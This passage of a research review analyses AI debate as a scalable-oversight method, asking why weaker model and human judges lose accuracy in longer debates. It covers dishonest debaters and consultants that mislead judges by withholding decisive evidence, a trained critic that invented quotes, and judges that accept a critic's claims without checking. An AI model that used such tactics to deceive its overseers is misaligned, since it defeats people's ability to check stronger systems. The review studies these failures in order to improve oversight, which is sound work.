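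The model can also represent differences between strong and weak judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each model judge its own sensitivity, so the same gap in quality leads one judge to a decisive preference and another to nearly a coin toss. In the illustration, a less sensitive judge is one with more noise. But permanently higher noise can't explain why only the weaker judges declined. If the sum of leads falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a judge with noise of 1 loses 6.2 points of accuracy, while a judge with noise of 2 loses only 3.7 points, from 65.5% to 61.8%. The same change in the speeches should therefore have reduced GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy more than the weaker judges'. For only the weaker judges to decline, their noise has to grow faster with debate length than GPT-4-Turbo's, or they have to value the speeches differently.

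More verdicts of the same kind would not show which of these happened. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves a related result for model judges that favour some feature of the items they compare. An item's apparent score is its quality plus the effect of the judge's bias, and if every item has its own unknown quality, no number of comparisons can separate the two. Comparing versions of the same item that differ only in that feature can separate them. A similar test for debate would keep the speeches fixed and add text with no new argument. If accuracy fell, stronger false arguments could not be the reason.

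### Ratings of speeches in each round

Khan and colleagues also had some evidence besides verdicts. For best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo had rated every candidate speech by how likely it made the speaker's answer seem. Across rounds, the incorrect debater's ratings fell and the correct debater's rose. They concluded that it becomes harder for the incorrect debater to convince GPT-4-Turbo as a debate goes on, which is close to the opposite of the hypothesis for this judge.

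The incorrect debater's 16 candidates also varied more in their ratings. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the incorrect debater had many poor arguments available, which the sampling discarded. The judge reads only the highest-rated candidate, so a fall in the typical candidate's rating might overstate how much the false case weakened in the actual debate.

GPT-4-Base also rated candidates and consistently gave the incorrect debater lower probabilities. These ratings are hard to interpret because the model strongly favored one answer position. In a separate attempt to measure judges' confidence, the model always chose answer A.

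A rating differs from a verdict because the scoring model sees only a stock reply in place of the opponent's speech ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong.") and has to answer A or B at once. A judge reads real speeches from both sides and reasons in writing before it decides.

Ratings can be very high when the reply is this weak. In one example from the paper, two candidate speeches argue that a story's narrator does not see a character named Gorb as a hero. Their ratings, converted from logarithms, are 99.98% and 95.4%. The gap was enough to choose between the speeches, but neither figure is a realistic estimate of the debater's chance of winning.

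The stock reply also affects how ratings change between rounds. It is the only opposition in round one, but by round two the transcript contains a real opposing speech, so the incorrect debater's rating could fall even if its second speech is as good as its first. As the transcript grows, each new speech makes up a smaller share of the scoring model's input, so both debaters' ratings should move closer to the model's assessment of the whole debate. If that assessment usually favours the true answer, the incorrect debater's rating will tend to fall for this reason alone.

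The rise in the correct debater's ratings is harder to dismiss. The correct debater also faces only a stock sentence in round one and a real opponent afterwards, which should have lowered its ratings. They rose anyway, so GPT-4-Turbo probably did find the true case more convincing as the debate went on. It is unclear whether this was because the correct debater's speeches improved or because the false case was weak once presented, since each rating covers both.

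### Can both results be right?

For GPT-4-Turbo, falling ratings for the incorrect debater are compatible with level accuracy, because ratings are probabilities, while accuracy counts only which answer the judge picks. Suppose the incorrect debater's probabilities in four debates are 90%, 40%, 40% and 40%. It wins one debate, and its average is 52.5%. If later speeches reduce the three lower figures to 10%, the average drops to 30%, but the incorrect debater still wins one debate. The judge has become more confident in its three correct verdicts, but its accuracy is still 75%.

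The written reasoning could also account for part of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo might favour the true answer more strongly when it answers immediately than when it reasons through a long transcript in writing. The two sets of results may also cover different rounds. Khan and colleagues used three rounds in all their other experiments, so the ratings probably stop at round three, while the accuracy curve continues to round six. The case for the false answer could in principle weaken up to round three and recover later.

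None of this justifies inferring from the level curve that incorrect debaters become more persuasive. The only direct measurements of GPT-4-Turbo's response to speeches in successive rounds favour the correct debater, and its verdicts show no clear trend either way. Defending the hypothesis would require arguing that the stock replies make the ratings misleading, or that the false case gains strength only in later rounds. Both are possible, but neither follows from the experiment.

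The ratings don't show whether incorrect debaters became more persuasive to the weaker judges, because they record only what GPT-4-Turbo found convincing. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have found the same speeches more convincing with each round. Its own ratings, or its confidence after each round, would have been more useful. Michael and colleagues used a similar measure with human judges, recording how much a debate raised their confidence in the true answer. A judge who moves from 50% to 80% gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits of information, which is about 0.23 bits per round over three rounds. They reported only the average per round, but calculating the gain for each round separately would show when a judge starts to move away from the truth. Finding out why would still require changing the speeches or the judge.

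## Evidence that the correct debater fails to present

Khan and colleagues proposed better recall of quotes as a remedy after studying debates that human judges got wrong. In their main test with people, 161 of 953 verdicts were wrong, 12% of those in debates and 22% of those in consultancies. The researchers read the transcript for each wrong verdict, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and noted every error that had contributed to the verdict. In most of the misjudged debates, the correct debater had chosen poor quotes. Often the correct debater didn't use a passage from the story that clearly supported the true answer or disproved one of the incorrect debater's claims. Correct debaters also commonly repeated quotes from earlier rounds instead of presenting new ones.

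### Why judges picked the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues had done a similar analysis of debates between people, many of them members of New York University's debate team. Both studies used human judges. The table gives the share of misjudged debates that had each problem, and a single debate could have several.

| Problem | GPT-4-Turbo debaters | Human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debater used the evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
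| Correct debater did not properly answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
| True answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | not a category |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 25% | 38% |
| True answer was only implicit in the story | 14% | 4% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 9% | 4% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 5% | 29% |

Judging by the percentages, there were about 57 misjudged debates with GPT-4-Turbo and about 24 with human debaters. With so few cases, the gap between 67% and 46% could be due to chance. But poor use of evidence was the most common problem in both studies, including the one with skilled human debaters.

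Neither team reported the same coding for debates that judges got right, so the table doesn't show how much poor quotes matter. If the correct debater also chose poor quotes in two thirds of the debates it won, its choice of quotes would not explain why it lost the others. The coders also knew that each verdict was wrong and could consult the story, so they could easily spot a passage the debater had missed. Still, human judges seem to care about quotes. In an earlier phase of the study by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotes to decide.

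The coding also gives a rough upper limit on the gain from better quotes. If better quotes had prevented the error in every debate where the correct debater used evidence poorly, the error rate would have fallen from 12% to about 4%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of those debates had other problems too.

All of these verdicts came from people who read three-round debates. Correct debaters may repeat themselves more when they have more rounds to fill, but Khan and colleagues did not code their six-round debates. Model judges may also make different mistakes from people.

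### Evidence recall

Evidence recall is the share of the decisive evidence for the true answer that the correct debater shows the judge. Suppose a story contains four decisive passages. A debater who quotes a new one each round reaches 25%, then 50%, then 75% recall over three rounds, while one who quotes the same passage every round stays at 25%. Both have presented three verified quotes, so counting quotes wouldn't distinguish them.

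The correct debater's recall can't fall as a debate continues, because its earlier quotes stay in the transcript. Poor recall can explain why a judge's accuracy stops rising, but it can't explain a fall on its own. For accuracy to fall, the incorrect debater has to add something persuasive while the correct debater repeats itself, or the judge has to get worse at weighing what it has read. In either case, better recall would offset the fall in accuracy without removing its cause.

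The earlier model of speech strengths can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Suppose the correct debater's speech has a strength of 0.9 if it contains a new decisive quote and 0.3 if it repeats an old one. The incorrect debater's speeches always have a strength of 0.5, and the judge's noise stays at 1. If the correct debater finds two of the four passages and then repeats them, accuracy peaks at 78.8% after two rounds and drops to 50% after six. If it finds all four, accuracy peaks at 94.5% after four rounds and is still 88.5% after six. Finding more passages makes the peak higher and later, but accuracy still declines once the correct debater runs out of new quotes, because the incorrect debater's speeches are stronger than repeated quotes.

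Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues measured recall. Doing so would require a list of the decisive passages for each question.

### How people and models use quotes

Michael and colleagues measured how much new material the debaters quoted. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, or 500 per pair. Human pairs quoted 362 characters of new material per round, while GPT-4 pairs quoted 127. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% of what humans quoted. Judges often struggled to get new quotes from GPT-4 even when they asked for them.

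Repetition accounts for only part of this gap. The larger problem was that GPT-4 quoted so little. Even if it had replaced every repeated quote with a new one of the same length, it would have shown the judge about 195 new characters per round, little more than half the human figure. The judges also rated GPT-4 lower than people for the quality of its evidence (2.2 against 2.5 on a five-point scale), and much lower for engaging with the opponent's arguments (1.6 against 2.5).

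These figures combine the correct and incorrect debaters. An incorrect debater presumably has fewer useful passages to choose from, and so more reason to repeat quotes. The correct debater may therefore have repeated less than 35% of its quotes.

A judge can see more of the story and still miss the part that matters. Quotes showed judges an average of 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies, but judges were more accurate in debates. In 52% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of their misjudged consultancies. A dishonest consultant can supply many genuine quotes while leaving out the one that would expose the false answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that quote if it finds it.

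Khan and colleagues also found that stronger debating models used more verified quotes and tended to use longer ones, while weaker models more often invented quotes or repeated themselves. Claude models quoted most often, but their quotes were short. Best-of-N sampling and having the model revise its speeches after criticism each raised the average number of verified quotes for every model tested.

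This fits the idea that better evidence makes a debater more persuasive, but doesn't prove it, because stronger models differ in many other ways. Judges were also told to trust only verified quotes, which gave those quotes an advantage. And more verified quotes need not mean higher recall. In best-of-N sampling, the scoring model could not read the story, so it could not detect when all 16 candidate speeches left out a decisive passage.

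### Quotes without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotes contribute by running debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotes, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo also as the judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, because the incorrect debater could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with both. Consultancy showed the same pattern.

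The benefit of quotes depends on having software to check them. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a trained critic routinely invented direct quotes instead of criticising the mathematics in a solution. Khan and colleagues found that even with the checking software, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes they had been told not to trust.

The judge did better when it saw only the quotes, even though the same model chose them in every version, which suggests that poor recall is only part of the problem. The correct debater must often have been able to find quotes good enough to win, and the incorrect debater's prose must have led the judge away from them. Recall may also have improved, because debaters with no arguments to write had more room for quotes. Either way, limiting the prose in each speech might help as much as improving the search for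 quotes. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments are more natural for human judges to read and closer to how people use language models. They did not report results for quotes-only debates of different lengths, so the comparison can't show whether the incorrect debater's prose misleads the judge more in later rounds.

A judge that reads the whole source has all the evidence without depending on either debater. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that every model judge was most accurate when it could read the source. Even Gemma 7B, a small Google model that did no better after reading a debate than with no help, improved when given the source, so it could evidently use the evidence when it had all of it. This is some evidence against the idea that weak judges can't handle a lot of text, although some of the articles were short.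 Such a judge may still find it harder to weigh two opposing cases than to find an answer in an article.

The image experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* comes closer to a test of ideal evidence. The judge sees only four of an image's 36 squares. With random squares, the judge recognised 60.6% of handwritten digits. A search program chose the four squares that made the judge most confident in the answer of a stronger classifier, which had seen the full image. This raised the judge's accuracy to 99.2%, the same as the stronger classifier's. When debaters chose the squares and the judge had to rely on those squares alone, accuracy reached 92.3% at best, even though the judge had been trained on such debates.

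A small amount of well-chosen evidence can therefore be enough. But the program had no opponent, and it chose squares to support an answer that was nearly always right. The result shows how much room there is for better selection, but it is little evidence of how a judge would respond to ideal quotes from one side and misleading ones from the other.

### When verified facts mislead the judge

Giving a judge verified facts can make its verdicts worse. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, debated each of 106 questions about invented continents three times. The debaters could read a page-long description of the continent, but the judge could not. After three rounds, the judge could ask another model whether the description supported particular claims, up to a fixed number of times. The table shows how often the incorrect debater won.

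| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The incorrect debater won more often when the judge could make a few checks than when it could make none. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but that figure comes from only 39 debates, while each of the others comes from 318. The effect is less certain for the smaller judge, whose increase of 2.8 percentage points with one check could be due to chance.

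The larger judge got some debates right without checks but wrong with them. About 60% of these went wrong because the checking model rejected a true or nearly true claim by the correct debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether there was a dispute. The checking model answered no, when it should have answered that the text did not address the point.

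The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of such cases, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the incorrect debater, and then took this as a reason to believe that debater's whole argument.

Verified quotes could mislead a judge in the same way, because the incorrect debater's quotes can pass the software check too. A judge that is impressed by the number of verified quotes and pays little attention to their relevance could become easier to fool as both sides add more. The correct debater might then lose despite having presented all the decisive evidence. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the judge chose what to check and the debates were all the same length.

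### An untested remedy

Khan and colleagues did not test whether better recall would stop accuracy from falling. No published experiment appears to have given only the correct debater better search or the ideal quotes and measured judge accuracy round by round. Two studies of automated fact-checking come close, but neither isolates the effect.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, had one model defend a claim and another attack it, with a third model as judge. They ran the system with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, with evidence from an automatic search, and with none. With a specially trained judge, the system was 3.0% more accurate than earlier methods on the fact-checkers' evidence and 1.8% more accurate on the search results. But both debaters always received the same evidence, so the study can't show what happens when only the correct side's evidence improves.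 The judge also ended each debate once the arguments stopped changing, so long and short debates differed in more than length.

He and colleagues noticed before training the judge that it struggled with complex claims that required long debates, even though the debaters' arguments were well reasoned. This suggests that the weakness was in the judge's deliberation. However, the observation comes from preliminary tests, and complex claims would be harder to judge however long the debate.

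*Tool-MAD* (2026) lets models search for new documents in every round. After the first round, each model reads its opponent's last answer before writing its search query, so it can look for evidence on the disputed point. Correct debaters in the story debates often failed to look for such evidence. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the system classified an average of 71% of claims correctly across four datasets, compared with 68% for a method that collects its documents before the debate. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 74% and 56.5%.

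The first gap is small enough to be chance, since each dataset contributed only 200 claims. The second is too large for that, but the two methods may differ in more than when they search. The models in *Tool-MAD* also try to agree and may change their answers, so neither has to keep defending a false answer. Even if fresh searches help a group of models find the truth, they may not help a correct debater against an opponent that won't change its answer.

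Outside an experiment, nobody knows which debater is correct, so any improvement in search has to go to both. Better search is then a remedy only if it helps the correct debater more than the incorrect one. This seems likely for questions about a story, because the true answer was based on the story, while a false answer has to rely on passages that can be misread. It is less obvious for a disputed scientific question, where better search could find many studies on either side.

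### Truths that are hard to quote

Better recall can't help when no passage is decisive. Khan and colleagues judged that the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of misjudged debates and required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%. For example, a character's motive may be clear to someone who has read the whole story even though no sentence states it. The correct debater then has to argue from several weak hints, while the incorrect debater may have one sentence that seems decisive. Evidence recall is also hard to define for such questions, because readers may disagree about which passages are decisive.

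The stories are short enough for a debater to read in full, but a debate about a scientific question might draw on thousands of papers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters argue about factual claims and must give a web address for each passage they cite. The judge can then see where a passage came from, but an accurate quote from an unreliable page is still poor evidence. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

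Julian Michael acknowledged in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that, for some years, debate had succeeded mainly on tasks with verified quotes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes part of that success to debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, since the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. The same paper found that debate can also help judges in coding and logic tasks where nothing is hidden from them. For example, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail. In such tasks, the judge needs someone to spot the error and show why it matters, and better recall of quotes would not help.

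Debate can also help people when there is no source text to quote. In Carro and colleagues' debates about little-known technologies, human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while most of the weaker model judges did not improve by a similar amount. The people read debates of the same kind and had no quotes either, so missing quotes can't be the reason the models failed to benefit.

The hardest cases involve knowledge that a debater can't put into a short argument. Michael and colleagues give the examples of an expert's trained intuition, a speaker's sense of what sounds right in a language, and practical skill at a specialised task. A model may have learned such things from millions of examples, none of which would persuade a judge on its own. Michael and colleagues suggest testing debate on such questions, or finding another way to get the knowledge out of the model.

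## How model judges handle additional rounds

Better evidence helps only if the judge can weigh it against the rest of the transcript. In experiments with untrained debaters and model judges, rounds after the first exchange have mostly changed accuracy very little. The clearest drops in accuracy came with small or older models.

### Biases that a longer transcript could feed

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges, including a preference for longer speeches. In a tournament where debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per speech, the wordier debaters earned higher ratings. For their other experiments, they asked for 100 words and rejected speeches under 70 or over 150. This bias probably explains little of the fall in accuracy in longer debates, because an extra round gives both sides the same extra space.

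A judge's bias towards one answer position could lower its accuracy more in longer debates. Suppose a judge decides 10% of debates by position alone and gets 80% of the rest right. If the answers are in swapped positions half the time, the verdicts based on position are right half the time, and overall accuracy is 77%. If longer transcripts confuse the judge and it decides 30% of debates by position, accuracy drops to 71%, although neither debater has become more persuasive. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, and Khan and colleagues suspected that it was guessing. It also lost accuracy in longer debates, but Khan and colleagues did not report position bias for each number of rounds, so the connection is speculative.

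The model judges were also overconfident, whereas human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, even with more than 98% confidence. Overconfidence makes a judge's confidence a poor measure of persuasion from round to round, though it doesn't change which answer the judge picks.

The fourth bias, trust in unverified quotes, helps debaters who invent evidence, and each extra round gives them another chance to do so. But GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the speeches in the experiment on debate length, used mostly verified quotes.

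### Which errors does a second reading fix?

Taking the majority verdict from three GPT-4-Turbo judgments of each debate raised accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of the errors, which implies that the error rate fell from about 21% to 17%. If the three judgments had erred independently, it would have fallen to about 11%. Most of the errors therefore recurred when the judge read the same debate again. Using more than three votes brought no further gain.

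Researchers could also take votes at each debate length to test whether longer debates make a judge noisier. If voting helped more after six rounds than after two, random errors would explain part of the decline.

Two to four sample debates with correct verdicts also raised the accuracy of the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, by up to 6 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not benefit, and it got worse as Khan and colleagues added more samples. This is consistent with trouble handling long inputs, since each sample added text to read.

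They then trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from debates between people. The model improved when trained to output only the right answer and got worse when trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. They concluded that deliberation is hard for language models. This supports their explanation that weak judges cannot deliberate well in longer debates, although the training did not vary the number of rounds.

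Newer judges have a related weakness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that they change their criteria depending on which two answers they compare. Having the judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced the problem substantially. A debate could cause the same drift if each round introduces a new consideration and the judge adopts it as a standard. Fixing the criteria before round one would be an easy way to test this.

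### Accuracy by number of rounds

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also varied the number of turns in debate and consultancy and saw no benefit from longer versions of either. The debate result matches that of the earlier experiment with one to six rounds, but the consultancy result does not, since Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more rounds.

A more recent paper, *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), uses debate to assess attempts to make a model break its safety rules. It measures agreement with the reference labels using κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, κ changed across rounds as follows.

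| Rounds of debate | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. The paper attributes the decline after round three to noise and accumulating errors, but the decline is only 0.011 and could be due to chance.

*MADRAG* (2026) reports a much sharper drop in a system for grading essays, where an advocate points out an essay's strengths, a skeptic points out its weaknesses, and a judge assigns the scores. Adding a second round greatly reduced agreement with the reference scores. Results were also poor when the skeptic spoke first. The paper suggests that one short line of argument is easier for the judge to turn into a score. Grading on a scale may be more easily disrupted than choosing between two answers, since a judge's score can shift by a point without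 a change in its overall opinion of the essay.

Comparisons between rounds need extra care when a judge is a small model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had pairs of model judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals. When a very small model was paired with a much stronger one, measured accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. Pairs of similar strength gained between 0.5 and 5 points. But the software recorded answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, so a model that formatted its first answer badly and a later one properly could appear to have learned from the debate. The paper does not present the gains as evidence of deliberation.

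None of these studies reports separately how well the true and false sides did at each length. Their curves therefore can't show whether false arguments grew stronger. (Groups of models that vote without a judge have a different pattern. In a small pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), most of the gain came between rounds one and four.)

### Debates with and without rebuttals

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests the value of later speeches more directly. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, played by the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In a shorter version, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening. The solutions are the same in both versions, so any difference in the judgments comes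 from the later speeches.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judge had access to all the information. The comparison protocol was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy can overstate the performance of a judge that always agrees. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 out of 1.

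The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy and how often the verdict was the same with and without rebuttals. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Same verdict without rebuttals | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
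| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 96.3% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 99.2% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 93.6% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 86.6% | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening speech provided nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming tasks, rebuttals roughly doubled the larger Qwen pair's token use, from about 31,000 to 60,000 tokens per problem.

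Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 of 988 from rejecting the solution to accepting it and 28 the other way. Its overall error rate hardly changed, but the published error counts show that rebuttals raised its acceptance of incorrect solutions from about 32% to 43% and of correct solutions from about 83% to 88%.

Proposers with incorrect solutions became more persuasive to this judge as the debate went on, which is close to what Khan and colleagues suggested. But proposers with correct solutions did too. The judge mostly became more likely to accept solutions, whether or not they were correct, and chance may explain much of the small difference between the two gains. The judge always read the critic's speech after the proposer's, so the proposer did not benefit from having the last word. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, acceptance of incorrect solutions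 instead fell from about 46% to 42%.

A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems for three of the pairings. Adding rebuttals changed macro-F1 by no more than 2 points in seven of the eight combinations of models and subjects. The exception was Qwen3-4B on mathematics, where the score fell from 0.625 to 0.575.

Longer consultancies did more harm on the mathematics problems. When the proposer could keep defending its solution without a critic, judges scored 7 to 11 points lower than when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues found in the transcripts that the extra advocacy led judges to agree with wrong answers. These judges could not ask questions, unlike those in the experiment where consultancy improved with more rounds. This difference supports the view that the questions caused the improvement.

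The format limits what these results imply for the hypothesis, because the critic may agree with the proposer and nobody is assigned a false answer to defend. One reader of the update objected that this is closer to assisted grading than to adversarial debate. An incorrect proposer has usually made an honest mistake, and a debater that knows its answer is false might use later rounds differently. The results also concern verdicts on finished answers, whereas in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an added rebuttal did help a deliberately weakened judge.

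### Checking a claim or repeating testimony

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split between pairings with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims for itself, for instance by tracing a program on the input that the critic says will break it. A judge that instead treats the critic's speech as testimony summarises what each side said and accepts one account without checking it.

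In one programming task, the solution had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. Without the debate, Qwen3.5-35B traced the examples from the problem statement and accepted the solution. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the program allowed totals that no tree can have. The judge then wrote its own test with three nodes, where the smallest possible total is 5. The program accepted a request for 3, so the judge rejected the solution.

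The judge gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection differently. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Rebuttals can have little effect on a judge's accuracy, whether or not the judge checks the debaters' claims. A judge that checks them may have already settled the question after the critic's opening. Without checking, the judge has no good way to tell which side's assertions are true, and a rebuttal only adds one more from each side.

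A judge's own checking can also lead it to a wrong verdict. In some debates, Qwen3.5-35B accepted a correct solution after the critic's opening but rejected it after the rebuttals, because it had invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake. The transcripts show that this can happen even when neither debater has misled the judge. The judge's instructions were to be sceptical and to verify everything independently. With simpler instructions, macro-F1 with rebuttals rose from 0.833 to 0.847, level with the score without rebuttals, but the change is within the margin of error.

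The figures for checking are less reliable than the verdicts. Claude Opus alone reviewed the transcripts, and no person checked a sample of its ratings. The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be due to sampling chance, but a judge that writes out a check may still be following the critic. Elasky and colleagues found signs of this in their update. Qwen3.5-35B recognised 87.5% of the cases it should have (its recall) when the critic was right, but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics are presumably wrong more often on hard problems, which would lower the second figure anyway. Even so, the researchers concluded that judges were probably accepting much of what the critic said without really checking it.

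If so, debate before these judges is only about as reliable as the critic. More rounds would help only if they changed the critic's assessment or prompted the judge to check something new.

### Judges that already have an opinion

A judge in the story debates starts out knowing almost nothing about the answer. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates about little-known technologies, model judges often knew the answer beforehand, so a debate could lower their accuracy as well as raise it. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters over three rounds, with speeches of up to 100 words. Each judge answered once before reading the debate and once after.

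| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, are statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy ended close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The debate seems to have made it abandon correct answers without giving it a reliable way to choose between the debaters. That is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the false side was more persuasive than the true one.

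In another version, the researchers instructed judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate sometimes pushed judges further towards that belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it when the belief was false, and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true. With a false belief, GPT-5.2, which had improved without an induced belief, fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

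The same speeches can therefore strengthen a true belief in one judge and a false belief in another. Part of a debater's apparent persuasiveness then comes from the judge. But the instructions may exaggerate this effect. Judges had to answer from their assigned perspective and also revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, which a model might interpret as conflicting demands.

A before-and-after comparison contrasts no debate with three rounds, so it doesn't show the effect of each additional round. Gemma's entire loss of accuracy may have occurred in the first round, in which case a one-round debate would have done just as much harm. To find out, researchers would have to stop the debate after each round and ask a fresh copy of the judge for its verdict, because a judge that has already answered might stick to its earlier choice.

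### Speaking last and arguing against one's beliefs

The order of speeches can also affect the verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 questions of morality and opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In sequential debates, the second speaker, which has the last word, won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings.

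Adding one speech to a debate can therefore change the result just by changing who speaks last. Adding a full round keeps the order the same but gives the second speaker another unanswered reply. The experiment on one to six rounds avoided this problem because its debaters wrote simultaneously. The effect of speaking order may also vary between judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on speaking order than a smaller Qwen model's did.

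Carro and colleagues (2025) also asked the models for their own opinions beforehand. All four were more persuasive when they argued for a position they held. This suggests that incorrect debaters are at a disadvantage when they argue against their own opinion. Yet when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without the rest of the debate, it preferred those that went against the debater's opinion. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more.

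An argument can look better on its own and still lose the debate. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show how accuracy changed. On a given question, the judge also chose the same position in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing, so its own views probably decided many debates.

Debaters' confidence can also rise during a debate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes 28 debates with an extra round of rebuttals, in which the models repeatedly estimated their chances of winning. Their average estimate rose from 49.7% at the opening to 58.6% at the close. Only one side can win, so the average should have stayed at 50%.

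Together, the two findings suggest that an incorrect debater might become more persuasive by convincing itself as it argues, which would remove the disadvantage of defending an answer it doubts. This is speculative, because expecting to win is different from believing one's answer. The correct debater may also grow more confident, and neither study measured whether rising confidence swayed a judge.

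### Debaters that may change their minds

If weak judges struggle to follow a long dispute, the debaters could try to settle it themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 difficult science and general-knowledge questions, keeping only those on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In their protocol, each model looks for the specific point behind the disagreement, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree, or after five turns. In the comparison debates, both models had to defend their original answers for all five turns.

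The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time with the collaborative protocol, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% when the two models wrote five turns of argument without reading each other's arguments.

That last figure is especially relevant to the hypothesis because it compares debate with another five-turn format. Judges did worse with debate in eight of the twelve combinations of models and question sets. Something about the interaction, beyond the number of turns, must have hurt them. A model arguing for a false answer may benefit from seeing the argument it has to attack.

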